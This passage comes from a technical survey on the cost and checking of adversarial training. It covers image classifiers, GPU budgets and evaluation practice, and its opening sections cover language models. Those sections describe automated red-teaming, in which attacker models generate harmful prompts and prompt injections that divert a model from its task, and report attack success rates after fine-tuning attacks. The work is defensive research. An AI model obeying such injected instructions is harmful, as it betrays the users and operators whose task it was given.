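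Robustness here means a low attack success rate, the share of harmful prompts that the model fully answers after an attacker has fine-tuned it. On AdvBench, a standard set of such prompts, the rate was 18.2% for the sequential version and 19.0% for the parallel one, well below the 56.0% after ordinary safety training. On another set, BeaverTails, the rate was 18.1% for the sequential version and 26.1% for the parallel one. The delay therefore probably reduces robustness somewhat, at least on some prompts. The parallel runs also used longer simulated attacks, which may have hidden part of the delay's effect.

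### Separate attackers for language models

Most systems that train language models to resist harmful prompts use a second language model to write the attacks, but writing attacks and training the defending model usually don't happen at the same time. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) switches between training the attacker and the defender every N steps, freezing one while the other trains. *MAGIC* (2026) also describes freezing the attacker while the defender trains.

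*Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) gives a more detailed refresh schedule. Each round runs two attacker training jobs, then one defender training job. In each attacker job, the attacker writes 16 attacks for each of 96 harmful behaviours, 1,536 in all. The second job starts with new attacks from the updated attacker. The defender then trains on the successful attacks if there are at least four. Every defender job therefore uses attacks from an attacker that has trained against the defender's current weights.

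Refreshing attacks this way takes a lot of compute because creating each new attack and testing it on the defender both require generating text. *Model-Agnostic Lifelong LLM Safety via Externalized Attack-Defense Co-Evolution* (2026) counts this compute separately from the compute used to update weights. A frozen model still generates text but needs no updates. The paper's method, EvoSafety, freezes the model it protects and trains a helper that writes safety instructions to accompany each prompt.

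*From Strategy Search to Policy Learning* (2025), which trains an attacker and a defender in rounds, gives the most concrete compute figures. For a model with seven billion weights, one round of searching for attacks and training both models takes about 1.5 hours on eight H800 GPUs, or 12 GPU-hours. The default four rounds take 48 GPU-hours. Most of the improvement came in the first two rounds, so the last two doubled the compute for a smaller gain.

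OpenAI has used a separate attacker on a much larger scale. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker model that specializes in prompt injections, which are instructions planted in material such as web pages or emails to divert a model from its task. The attacker first trains against a varied group of defender models that learn at the same time. The finished attacker then generates attacks for training a production model, GPT-5.6. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of one set of these attacks and kept the stronger half for testing.

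The first stage used about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) of a recent production model, but one attacker can train several defenders, which spreads that computation across them. Wallace and colleagues don't give a refresh interval within the GPT-5.6 run, but they describe stronger attackers for each successive production model since GPT-5.2. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT‑Red* (2026), dates the start of the practice to GPT-5.3. An earlier OpenAI post, *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), describes continuously retraining the model behind the company's web browser against its best automated attacker, prioritizing attacks that still succeed. It doesn't give a refresh interval or the computing power used.

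Another approach is to train one model to play both attacker and defender continuously, as Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) do in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*. They argue that when the two sides take turns, attackers overfit to weaknesses the defender has already fixed, while defenders lag behind new threats.

Separate workers can also add delay after an attack is finished. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) studies this in ordinary reinforcement learning for language models, with four GPUs generating examples and two training on them. Finished examples grow older while they wait in a shared pool, so the paper limits how many can build up. In a test on a larger model, training with this limit was more accurate than unrestricted parallel training and took almost as little time per step. An attack pool probably needs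 a similar limit, since adding more attack workers than the trainer can keep up with would only lengthen the queue.

### How stale can an attack be?

The most direct evidence is a test in the PATCHER paper that reused each attack for 200, 500 or 1,000 defence updates. The last three columns show attack success rates on three sets of harmful prompts, so lower is better. The passes per update are calculated assuming 300 attack steps in every run.

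| Updates per attack | Passes per update | AdvBench | BeaverTails | HEx-PHI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 3.5 | 8.8% | 13.9% | 16.6% |
| 500 | 2.6 | 11.0% | 12.5% | 18.8% |
| 1,000 | 2.3 | 18.2% | 18.1% | 26.5% |

Going from 200 to 500 updates between refreshes made little difference, but going from 500 to 1,000 raised the success rate by 5.6 to 7.7 points on all three sets. If the runs made the same total number of updates, refreshing every 500 would require only about 13% more passes than refreshing every 1,000. The lower success rate seems worth the extra passes, although the main experiments used 1,000.

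PATCHER's theory predicts that reusing attacks has a gradual effect. The bound on the relative error in the defender's gradient contains a reuse term, η²M₋M₊Tk, where η is the learning rate, T is the number of attack steps, k is the number of reuses, and M₋ and M₊ are upper limits on the curvature of the attack and defence losses. This term is small when η is small. But the curvature limits are unknown, so the formula can't be used to find the point between 500 and 1,000 updates where robustness began to fall. That point was observed with a learning rate of 0.00001 and attacks on weights, so it can't be assumed to be a safe delay for image classifiers.

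For images, the closest evidence with a robustness measurement comes from "free" training, which updates the weights and the perturbation after the same backward pass. The newest part of the attack is therefore always one update old when the next pass uses it. In Pan and Yao's benchmark, "free" training was as robust as PGD without weight averaging. The methods differ in other ways, but training with a delay of one update can evidently still produce useful robustness. None of the image experiments covered here tested delays of several updates.

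At the other extreme, the attacker never changes. Wallace and colleagues compared defenders trained against a frozen language model with defenders trained against an attacker that kept learning. The learning attacker produced the fastest gains and the best final robustness. But the frozen attackers had also never trained to attack, so the comparison can't separate the effect of staleness from the effect of skill. In another experiment, attacks that succeeded against one of nine defender models didn't always succeed against the other eight, which suggests that attacks can become less effective when the target's weights change enough.

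Both theories imply that the number of updates matters less than how far the weights move, so attacks go stale faster when the learning rate is high. A run with stale attacks can measure the loss of strength directly:

$$\text{gap}=L\big(\theta_t,\hat x(\theta_t)\big)-L\big(\theta_t,\hat x(\theta_{t-\tau})\big)$$

Stale attacks can be checked by measuring the gap between the current model's loss on a fresh attack and its loss on the stale one. If this gap is a large fraction of the increase in loss from clean images to the fresh attack, the delay is too long. Computing one fresh PGD-7 attack every hundred updates adds about 1% to the number of forward and backward passes. The check is most useful near the peak learning rate, where the weights change fastest.

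## Checking that a faster run has not lost robustness

Stale attacks, half precision, one-step attacks and large batches can all lower robustness while clean accuracy and training loss look normal. The drop in robustness shows up only under an attack that the shortcut hasn't weakened. It makes sense to run a fast attack throughout training, while problems can still be fixed, and much stronger attacks on the finished model.

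### During training

The simplest check is to run a five-step PGD attack on one training batch after each epoch, as Wong and colleagues did to rescue plain FGSM training. Stopping when accuracy under this attack dropped raised the robust accuracy of a run with an oversized attack step (16/255) from 0.00% to 40.38%. But the stopped model had only 70.93% clean accuracy, compared with 86.05% for the full run, presumably because training ended while the learning rate was still high. Restoring earlier weights and continuing to train is usually better than stopping.

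A fuller version of the check runs as follows.

1. Choose 512 training images and 512 held-out images, and use the same ones every time.
2. After each epoch, put the network in evaluation mode, turn off half precision and attack both groups with PGD-10 at the training ε.
3. Save the weights whenever accuracy on the held-out images reaches a new high.
4. If accuracy on the training images drops by more than about ten points, reload the saved weights. Then train with a multi-step attack until accuracy recovers, or reduce the attack step before continuing.

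Checking robustness on training images detects catastrophic overfitting, and checking it on held-out images also detects robust overfitting. FGSM accuracy jumps during catastrophic overfitting, and monitoring it requires no extra computation because the training loop already records it.

Accuracy p measured on n random images has a standard error of √(p(1−p)/n). At 45% accuracy, this is 4.4 percentage points for 128 images, 2.2 for 512 and 0.5 for 10,000. Using the same images each time removes most of this noise from comparisons between epochs. On CIFAR-10, the check takes about 11 passes over 1,024 images, which adds 11% to an epoch of FGSM training and 3% to an epoch of PGD-7. With 128 images in each group, the check adds about 3% to an FGSM epoch.

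The check needs its own attack code, since calling the training loop's attack function would repeat any bug in it.

### Testing the finished model

The final tests should run in FP32 and evaluation mode, starting with clean accuracy. If that differs from the training log by more than a few tenths of a point, the image preprocessing or the stored batch normalization averages are probably wrong. (Different PyTorch and torchvision versions alone shifted clean accuracy by up to 0.16 points in the tests behind *RobustBench*.)

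The next test is PGD with many steps and several random restarts. Wong and colleagues, for example, used 50 steps and ten restarts. An image counts as robust only if every attempt fails. On their ImageNet model at ε = 4/255, going from one restart to ten lowered accuracy only from 30.28% to 30.18%, so the starting point hardly mattered. A similar test increases the number of steps until accuracy stops falling. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* summarizes an evaluation checklist that also includes proof that attacks have converged, varied attacks, and attacks adapted to the defence.

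Raising ε is another useful test. At ε = 0.5, an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey, so no classifier can do better than chance. If a CIFAR-10 model still scores well above 10% there, the attack is failing to find adversarial examples that exist.

AutoAttack comes last because it takes the most compute. It usually gives lower robust accuracy than PGD, and the size of the drop varies between training methods. The table gives robust accuracy for four models. For Wong's two models, the AutoAttack figures come from the *RobustBench* project page and the PGD figures from the original paper, so the two sets of figures may be for slightly different weights.

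| Model | PGD | AutoAttack | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wong, FGSM, CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | 46.06% | 43.21% | 2.9 |
| Wong, FGSM, ImageNet, ε = 4/255 | 30.18% | 26.24% | 3.9 |
| Zhang, FGSM, ImageNet, ε = 2/255 | 40.27% | 36.02% | 4.3 |
| Zhang, PGD-4, ImageNet, ε = 2/255 | 38.45% | 36.04% | 2.4 |

Among the models that Zhang and colleagues trained with large batches, the FGSM-trained model has 1.8 points higher robust accuracy than the PGD-trained one under PGD-10, but the two are level under AutoAttack. A comparison between a one-step method and a slower one should therefore use AutoAttack.

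The RobustBench group found that AutoAttack on one V100 GPU took 11.8 hours for a robust CIFAR-10 WRN-28-10 and 1.6 hours for a ResNet-18 on 5,000 ImageNet images. Testing can easily take longer than a fast training run. One run is enough, though, because repeating it with four random seeds changed robust accuracy by less than 0.02 points.

Reduced versions of the full attack are good enough for choosing between settings. The RobustBench group used one of AutoAttack's PGD variants, with three target classes and 20 steps for each, and came within half a point of the full result on average. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) left out the FAB attack and made other cuts, and its figures were about 0.5% higher than the public leaderboard's. The difference doesn't matter if every model in a comparison gets the same test, but such figures aren't comparable with leaderboard results.

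### Current practice

AutoAttack remains the standard tool of RobustBench, according to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026). On the project page, the maintainers ask for the full four-attack version, invite outside researchers to submit attacks designed for a particular model, and list the lowest accuracy found under any attack. ImageNet results use a fixed set of 5,000 validation images.

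Many papers report results for several attacks. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) reports FGSM, PGD-20, PGD-100, C&W (which uses a different loss) and AutoAttack. It also reports the share of images the model classifies correctly under all of the first four, which is more informative than the lowest single figure. If two attacks each break a different half of the images, accuracy is 50% under each attack, but the model is robust on none of the images.

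*Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that attacks at 8/255 change images so much that simple detectors catch nearly all of the attacked images. This is a fair criticism of the benchmark as a model of real attackers, but it matters less when checking whether a faster run produces a model that resists the same attack as well as another model trained for the same ε.

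### Gradient masking and its 16-bit imitation

Gradient masking occurs when a model's gradients mislead the attack, so the model seems robust although harmful perturbations exist. For example, a model that rounds its input to a few levels has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, so PGD never moves from its starting point. *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (2026) reports that many early defences relied on masking and that stronger attacks later broke them. RobustBench therefore excludes models that have zero gradients, randomness in the forward pass or an optimization loop in the forward pass.

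Random search is a good way to expose masking because it doesn't use gradients. AutoAttack prints a warning if its random-search component, Square Attack, lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient attacks finish. The RobustBench group added the warning because AutoAttack had overestimated the robustness of the model mentioned earlier by 11 points. Other signs of masking are a one-step attack that beats PGD and accuracy that stays high at a very large ε.

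Underflow in an FP16 attack can look the same, because the attack leaves some pixels unchanged and the model appears robust. The fault is in the attack's arithmetic, so an attacker using FP32 wouldn't have this problem. Training might make the underflow worse, since a network can lower its adversarial loss by becoming so confident that its gradients underflow. Nobody seems to have tested whether this happens.

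Repeating the attack on the same images with the same starting noise separates the possible causes. Each row below changes one thing, and run A uses the training attack's settings.

| Run | Precision | Batch | Loss | If accuracy is lower than in the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | FP16 | 128 | averaged | (starting point) |
| B | FP32 | 128 | averaged | FP16 weakened the attack, probably by underflow |
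| C | FP32 | 128 | summed | the attack depends on the size of the gradient, for example through a safeguard against division by zero |
| D | FP32 | 1 | summed | images in a batch affect one another, for example through batch normalization in training mode |

With one image per batch, the sum and the average are the same, so run D tests only the grouping. Five hundred images are enough, and repeating run D with new noise shows how many results change by chance. A direct test for underflow is to count the entries of the pixel gradient that are exactly zero in FP16 but not in FP32.

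The design follows the experiments of Redgrave and Crum on ordinary classifiers. The effects on robust models could be smaller or larger.

FP32 doesn't remove every numerical problem, as *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* shows for cross-entropy. One of AutoAttack's PGD variants avoids part of the difficulty with a different loss, the difference of logits ratio:

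$$\text{DLR}(z,y)=-\frac{z_y-\max_{i\neq y}z_i}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}}$$

Here z contains the model's class scores, z_y is the score of the correct class, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest scores. Multiplying every score by ten leaves the ratio unchanged, but it can shrink the cross-entropy gradient of a correctly classified image almost to zero. If accuracy under attack falls sharply when this loss replaces cross-entropy, the model's high confidence was probably weakening the cross-entropy attack and making the model look more robust than it is.

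### Which differences mean something

Two runs of the same program with different random seeds end with different robust accuracy. If the variation in Zhang's results (about 1.5 points for FGSM training and 0.5 for PGD training) is a standard deviation s, the difference between two averages of n runs has a standard error of

$$s\sqrt{2/n}$$

With three runs each, this is 1.2 points for FGSM and 0.4 for PGD. A common rule is to distrust any difference smaller than two standard errors. The table applies this rule to Zhang's results, assuming that accuracy varies as much under AutoAttack as under PGD.

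| Comparison | Difference | Two standard errors | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training, batch 512 to 3,072 with LAMB (AutoAttack) | −1.4 | 0.8 | probably real |
| FGSM training, same change (AutoAttack) | −1.2 | 2.4 | could be chance |
| PGD training, 32-bit to 8-bit gradients (PGD-10) | −0.55 | 0.8 | could be chance |
| FGSM training, same change (PGD-10) | −3.9 | 2.4 | probably real |
| FGSM against PGD training, batch 3,072 (PGD-10) | +1.8 | 1.8 | borderline |

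Detecting a difference of d points by this rule takes about 8(s/d)² runs of each method. For a one-point difference, this is 2 runs with PGD training and 18 with FGSM. Eighteen 12-minute FGSM runs take less than four hours, so there is little reason to use too few seeds on CIFAR-10. The rule is also lenient, because three runs give only a rough estimate of the spread.

An average can hide runs that collapsed. Wong and colleagues trained an older one-step method on MNIST with ten seeds and got a robust accuracy of 34.58% ± 36.06, compared with 86.21% ± 0.75 for their own version. With a spread that wide, some of the older method's runs must have failed almost completely while others did fairly well. It is better to report the result for every seed and count the collapses.

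A small spread between runs doesn't show that a method will stay robust at other settings. In *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), FGSM training with a random start reached 43.17% ± 0.34 accuracy under AutoAttack at ε = 8/255, but 0.00% in every run at 12/255. "Free" training still reached 28.04% at 12/255 but collapsed at 16/255. The checks therefore need to be repeated whenever ε changes.

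### Comparing speed fairly

A fair timing comparison changes only the training method and keeps the network, ε, training data, hardware, precision and test attack the same. Published times rarely meet these conditions. Wong and colleagues reran the public code for "free" training on their own machine and measured 674 minutes, compared with 785 in the original report. They acknowledge that the accuracy figures they copied from earlier papers came from weaker test attacks and different networks.

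Time to a fixed robust accuracy, such as the 45% target of Wong and colleagues, is a better measure than time per epoch because methods need different numbers of epochs. This holds provided each method has its own tuned learning rate.

The time to reach a robustness target depends on the target and the test attack. The released CIFAR-10 model scores 43.21% under AutoAttack, so it would miss a 45% target that it passes under PGD. Reporting the time to two or three targets, all measured with AutoAttack, would make it harder for the choice of target to favour one method.

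The reported training time should include collapsed runs. If a method takes t minutes per run and a fraction p of its runs fail, the expected time to one good model is t/(1−p), assuming each failure is detected only at the end of the run. A six-minute method that fails half the time therefore takes twelve minutes on average. The reported time should also include data loading, compilation and the checks after each epoch. If the methods use different numbers of GPUs, GPU-hours should appear next to the elapsed time.

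### Finding the fault

When a fast run fails a test, the surest way to find the cause is to undo the shortcuts one at a time, starting with the easiest. The table lists the most likely faults.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Test |
|---|---|---|
| PGD accuracy on training images falls to near zero while FGSM accuracy jumps | Catastrophic overfitting | PGD-10 in FP32 after each epoch |
| Robust accuracy falls on held-out images but rises on training images | Robust overfitting | Compare the two groups; go back to the best saved weights |
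| Robust accuracy is low throughout, clean accuracy is unusually high | Training attack too weak, often because ε or the step size is in the wrong units | Measure the largest pixel change; it should be close to ε |
| Robust accuracy is higher in FP16 than in FP32 | Underflow in the attack | Count zero entries in the pixel gradient |
| The model seems more robust when attacked in larger batches | Averaged loss with a minimum gradient length, or batch normalization in training mode | Runs B, C and D above |
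| Square Attack breaks images that gradient attacks couldn't | Gradient masking | Square Attack with 30 restarts |
| Robust accuracy drops after the batch grows | Learning rate too low for the batch, or too few updates | Scale the rate; then repeat with as many updates as before |
| Results vary widely between seeds | Some runs are collapsing | Look at each seed's PGD accuracy by epoch |
| The optimizer skips many updates | Overflow in FP16 | Log the loss scale, or switch to BF16 |
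| Loss is much higher on fresh attacks than on the stored ones | Stale weights | Shorten the delay |
| Extra attack steps take longer on many GPUs than on one | Gradient exchange during the attack | Time K = 1 and K = 7 on both |

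## Estimating what a given set of GPUs can train

GPU-hours, the number of GPUs multiplied by the hours they run, make runs of different sizes comparable. The table converts published ImageNet runs to GPU-hours, and its last column shows how long each would take on four GPUs of the same type with no communication delay. *$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024) found that a typical academic researcher can use four GPUs for days at a time.

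| Run | Network | GPUs | ε | Attack steps | Epochs | GPU-hours | Days on four GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues | ResNet-101 | 128 V100 | 16/256 | 30 | 110 | 4,864 | 51 |
| Xie and colleagues | ResNet-152 | 128 V100 | 16/256 | 30 | 110 | 6,656 | 69 |
| Balaji and colleagues | ResNet-50 | 64 V100 | set per image | 30 | 110 | 5,888 | 61 |
| Balaji and colleagues | ResNet-152 | 128 V100 | set per image | 30 | 110 | 12,032 | 125 |
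| Zhang and colleagues, PGD | ResNet-50 | 6 V100 or P100 | 2/255 | 4 | 30 | 301 | 3.1 |
| Zhang and colleagues, FGSM | ResNet-50 | 6 V100 or P100 | 2/255 | 1 | 30 | 77 | 0.8 |
| Wong and colleagues, "free" | ResNet-50 | 4 RTX 2080 Ti | 2/255 or 4/255 | 4 replays | 92 | 155 | 1.6 |
| Wong and colleagues, FGSM | ResNet-50 | 4 RTX 2080 Ti | 2/255 or 4/255 | 1 | 15 | 49 | 0.5 |

Wong and colleagues' FGSM run used consumer graphics cards and took about a hundredth of the GPU-hours of the smallest 128-GPU run. Engineering accounts for only part of that gap, because the runs also differ in network, ε, attack and GPU.

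The next table breaks down the GPU-hours for four ResNet-50 runs. The entry for Balaji and colleagues is a range because their method searches for a suitable ε for each image, which adds one or two ten-step attacks per image in every epoch after the 30 warm-up epochs.

| Run | Epochs × passes per update | Passes over the training set | GPU-hours per pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balaji and colleagues | 110 × 31, plus the search | 4,200 to 5,000 | 1.2 to 1.4 |
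| Zhang and colleagues, PGD | 30 × 5 | 150 | 2.0 |
| Zhang and colleagues, FGSM | 30 × 2 | 60 | 1.3 |
| Wong and colleagues, FGSM | 15 × 2 | 30 | 1.6 |

One pass over ImageNet took 1.2 to 2.0 GPU-hours in every run, so nearly all of the gap comes from the number of passes. Half precision and small images presumably made up for the slower consumer cards.

Excluding the search for ε, the run by Balaji and colleagues used 7.3 times as many epochs as the FGSM run and 15.5 times as many passes per update. The FGSM run needed fewer epochs because of its short cyclic schedule, which counts as engineering, but it could use fewer passes only because ε was small. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's experiments, one-step training with a random start collapsed on ImageNet at 6/255, so 49 GPU-hours would not be enough to train a model for 16/255.

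Comparing runs with the same ε and network gives a fairer measure of the engineering. At 2/255, the PGD run of Zhang and colleagues took six times as many GPU-hours as the FGSM run of Wong and colleagues. The FGSM-trained model was 1.8 points less accurate on clean images but 3 points more accurate under attack, even though it was tested with 50 attack steps instead of 10. The recipes and GPUs still differ, but a sixfold saving with no visible loss of accuracy under PGD is more believable than a hundredfold one.

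Published timings are also only a rough guide, even for the same recipe. Balaji and colleagues copied the settings of Xie and colleagues, and both groups trained a ResNet-101 on 128 V100s, but one run took 78 hours and the other 38. The longer run included a search for ε, which adds 23% to 47% more passes and leaves a factor of about 1.4 to 1.7 unexplained. The groups used different software, which may account for the rest.

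### More machines save time, not GPU-hours

Zhang and colleagues' timings show how GPU-hours change as a run uses more machines. Each machine has six GPUs, and every run lasts 30 epochs. The rows for the fast interconnect use the epoch times estimated earlier.

| Attack | Setup | Elapsed time | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 4 steps | One machine | 50.2 h | 301 |
| PGD, 4 steps | Six machines, ethernet | 16.3 h | 588 |
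| PGD, 4 steps | Six machines, fast interconnect | 9.0 h | 323 |
| FGSM | One machine | 12.9 h | 77 |
| FGSM | Six machines, ethernet | 9.2 h | 333 |
| FGSM | Six machines, fast interconnect | 2.2 h | 80 |

On Ethernet, the PGD run finished three times as fast but used almost twice the GPU-hours. A perfect network would only bring the total back to about 301 GPU-hours, because the same number of images still has to go through the same number of passes.

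Someone with many settings to compare can finish more runs by training one on each machine than by distributing each run across machines. In 50 hours, six machines on ethernet can finish six separate PGD runs, or three distributed runs one after another. Separate runs also avoid the accuracy loss from a larger batch. Distributed training is better when one result is urgent or a single run would take weeks.

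### What academic laboratories have

In April 2024, Khandelwal and colleagues surveyed 50 academic researchers, mostly PhD students, at 35 institutions about the hardware they could use for one project. Researchers typically had four GPUs for days at a time. The better-equipped had four for weeks, or 8 to 16 for days. The most common cards were the RTX 3090, the A6000 and the A100, and 10% had access to the H100, then NVIDIA's newest data-centre GPU.

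Of the respondents, 85% had no budget for renting GPUs in the cloud, and 41% said that their cluster didn't support jobs on more than one machine. Those 41% can't do the six-machine runs above on their cluster, however fast its network. Some respondents waited two or three days for GPUs to become free, and longer before conference deadlines. Two thirds rated their satisfaction with their cluster three out of five or lower.

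The survey is small, and its respondents came through personal contacts, Twitter and Slack channels, so the percentages are rough. They also don't show how widely access to GPUs varied. One professor at a liberal arts college had a single desktop computer with four RTX 3090s, while a Swiss respondent expected a national programme to provide thousands of H100s to the country's universities. A newer survey of this kind is hard to find, and access has probably changed since 2024.

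Four GPUs running for three days provide 288 GPU-hours, which is enough for several FGSM runs on ImageNet and almost enough for the four-step PGD run. Over three weeks, they provide 2,016 GPU-hours, less than half of what Xie and colleagues used for their smaller run.

### The compute behind record models

The strongest CIFAR-10 models are a better test of what small laboratories can match, because their training recipes are public and the images are tiny. Bartoldson and colleagues set the 2024 record, 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack, with a network of 366 million weights trained on 500 million images. Their paper reports floating-point operations (FLOPs, single additions and multiplications) but not GPU-hours.

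They count a backward pass as two forward passes, so an ordinary training step takes as much compute as three forward passes. Their method uses PGD-10 with the TRADES loss.

1. Each of the ten attack steps takes one forward pass and a backward pass for the pixels only, which costs about as much as a forward pass. That makes 20.
2. TRADES adds one forward pass on the clean images during the attack, for 21.
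3. The weight update takes two forward passes, on the clean and the attacked images, and a backward pass through both, which costs four. The total is 27.

An adversarial training step therefore takes nine times as much compute as an ordinary one. This is less than the 11 passes counted for PGD-10 in earlier sections, mostly because backward passes take less compute during the attack.

A WideResNet needs about 290 FLOPs per weight to process one CIFAR-10 image. Multiplying by 27 gives the formula that Bartoldson and colleagues use:

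$$\text{FLOPs}\approx 7822\times N\times D$$

N is the number of weights and D is the number of images seen in training, counting repeats. The record run comes to 7822 × 366 million × 500 million, or about 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOPs.

To convert this to hours, we need the speed of a GPU. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that 10³⁰ FLOPs would take 25,000 H100s about 3,000 years, which implies 4.2 × 10¹⁴ FLOPs per second per GPU. At that speed, the record run would take about 950 GPU-hours.

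Real programs run slower than manufacturers' quoted speeds. With default code, training language models took six times as long as Khandelwal and colleagues estimated from FLOPs and those speeds. Their best settings ran 4.3 times as fast, which reduces the error to a factor of about 1.4. Image networks may differ, so a factor of three is a reasonable guess for careful but not expert work. At that factor, the record run would take about 2,800 GPU-hours, or a month on four H100s.

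That is slow, but a well-equipped university group could do it. The work that led to the run would be harder for such a group. Bartoldson and colleagues, who work at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, report 238 training runs and more than 10²² FLOPs in total, which would occupy the same four GPUs for about seven months.

### How much robustness more compute buys

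From those runs, Bartoldson and colleagues fitted a formula for the loss on attacked test images:

$$L=\frac{A}{N^{0.24}}+\frac{B}{D^{0.23}}+E$$

The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second shrinks as it trains on more images. E is the loss that would remain if network size and the number of training images were both unlimited. For images from their best generator, the fitted constants are A = 6.69, B ≈ 7.5 and E ≈ 0.56. A second fit converts the loss L into accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack, as 1.2575 − 0.7496 × L. This accuracy tends to be about a percentage point higher than accuracy under AutoAttack.

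For the record run, L is about 0.695 and the predicted accuracy is 73.6%. Ten times the compute, split evenly between a larger network and more images, lowers L to 0.663 and raises accuracy by about 2.4 points, to 76.0%. With unlimited compute, accuracy would reach about 84% with these images and about 90% with perfect ones.

Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, reached a similar result from smaller runs. They trained 320 CIFAR-10 models, which took more than 10,000 GPU-hours, and varied the network, loss, number of attack steps, number of epochs and use of synthetic images. They then took the best AutoAttack accuracy at each level of compute and fitted a curve:

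$$\text{accuracy}=C\times\text{FLOPs}^{\,0.01}$$

Ten times the compute multiplies accuracy by 10^0.01, or 1.023, which raises it by 1.7 points from 73.7%. Because the paper rounds the exponent to two decimals, the gain could be from 0.9 to 2.6 points. Electricity use grows almost in proportion to compute.

The two estimates agree fairly well, but they aren't fully independent because Bhavya Kailkhura is an author of both papers. Debenedetti and colleagues also used at most a million synthetic images, so their curve may miss some of the benefit of more data. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) cites both papers as evidence that scale alone is not a full solution for vision models. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) also found diminishing returns in 36 models, most of which had no adversarial training. Ten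 times more training data lowered the success rate of simple image changes by about three percentage points.

Diminishing returns make a record expensive to beat, but they also make it cheap to come close.

### A week on four H100s

Suppose a lab has four H100s and wants to train the most robust CIFAR-10 classifier it can in a week. The compute budget depends on these assumptions.

1. The four GPUs sit in one machine and nobody else uses them for seven days, which gives 4 × 168 = 672 GPU-hours.
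2. A fifth of that, 134 GPU-hours, goes to timing tests, robustness checks, a possible restart and the final AutoAttack run. Scaling up the RobustBench group's timing to a network 3.4 times as large gives about 40 hours for AutoAttack, even if an H100 were no faster than a V100.
3. The GPUs reach a third of full speed, 1.4 × 10¹⁴ FLOPs per second each. The remaining 538 GPU-hours then provide 2.7 × 10²⁰ FLOPs.
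4. The recipe is the one that Bartoldson and colleagues published, with PGD-10 and the TRADES loss at ε = 8/255, batches of 2,048 and a learning rate of 0.1. Nobody tunes it further.
5. The network is a WideResNet-58-12 with 122 million weights.
6. The synthetic training images already exist.

Dividing 2.7 × 10²⁰ by 7822 × 122 million gives about 280 million images, or 137,000 updates. The formula above predicts 71.5% accuracy under PGD, so accuracy under AutoAttack would be perhaps 70.5%. The best published model before the 2024 record reached 71.07%.

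The speed of the GPUs is the least certain assumption, but it has little effect on the result.

| Share of full speed | Images in the week | Predicted accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| One sixth (default code) | 140 million | 70.4% |
| One third | 280 million | 71.5% |
| About 70% (well-tuned code) | 600 million | 72.6% |

A timing test can replace the guess within minutes. The plan allows 134 hours for 137,000 updates, so each update, including its attack, must finish in 3.5 seconds. Khandelwal and colleagues time three passes and three updates on random data, after one warm-up, and scale the result to the full run. The same method works here if the timing covers the whole attack loop. Each GPU would handle 512 images per update. If they don't fit in memory, gradient accumulation solves the problem.

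At 3,072 bytes each, 280 million images take about 860 GB, which is manageable, but generating them may not be. Debenedetti and colleagues treat the compute for synthetic images as negligible, which makes sense for a million images that many runs reuse. But Bartoldson and colleagues' best generators take 18 or 20 steps per image, each with at least one forward pass, while training on an image once takes 27 passes. If the generator needed as much arithmetic per pass as the classifier, generating the images would take at least two thirds as much compute as training on them once. A small laboratory should look for a released set or train on a smaller one several times.

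On ImageNet, the same 538 GPU-hours would be enough for one PGD run like Zhang and colleagues' and four FGSM runs like Wong and colleagues', even if H100s were no faster than the older cards. Training Xie and colleagues' ResNet-101 would exceed that budget, taking nearly 13 days even if an H100 were four times as fast as a V100.

The hardware for such a week costs about 500 dollars if the laboratory owns it, without electricity or staff. Khandelwal and colleagues put the price of a machine with four H100s at about 130,000 dollars in 2024, which is 0.74 dollars per GPU-hour over five years of constant use. Renting costs more. They estimate that a machine with eight A100s costs less than 200,000 dollars to buy and about 650,000 dollars to reserve in the cloud for five years.

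### Did faster training open the field?

Wong and colleagues argued that the compute needed for adversarial training had slowed research, because few people could train large networks or try new ideas quickly, and they hoped shorter runs would speed it up. The GPU-hour figures support the claim that compute slowed research. Kannan and colleagues' early ImageNet run used 53 GPUs for six days, or about 7,600 GPU-hours, which would take four such GPUs eleven weeks. The FGSM run takes half a day on four consumer cards. On CIFAR-10, where a run takes minutes, Pan and Yao could compare more than twenty fast methods with several seeds each.

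It is harder to show that more academics entered the field as a result. Nobody seems to have counted how many academics trained robust models before and after 2020, and GPUs became faster and cheaper to use over the same years, which could also explain an increase.

The opposite claim is that the best results again come from large budgets. AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 44% for the model of Mądry and colleagues to 71% by 2023. Debenedetti and colleagues observe that the top models are often very large and come from industrial laboratories with a lot of compute. Their regression on the 320 models suggests that the main drivers are synthetic data, the choice of loss and the number of weights, and both synthetic data and additional weights take compute.

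The budget above suggests that this claim holds more for research programmes than for single runs. A laboratory with four H100s could repeat the 2024 record in about a month, or come within about three points of it in a week. It couldn't run the 238 experiments that showed which settings to use, so it depends on large laboratories publishing those settings. Debenedetti and colleagues warn that some of the top methods are hard to reproduce exactly.

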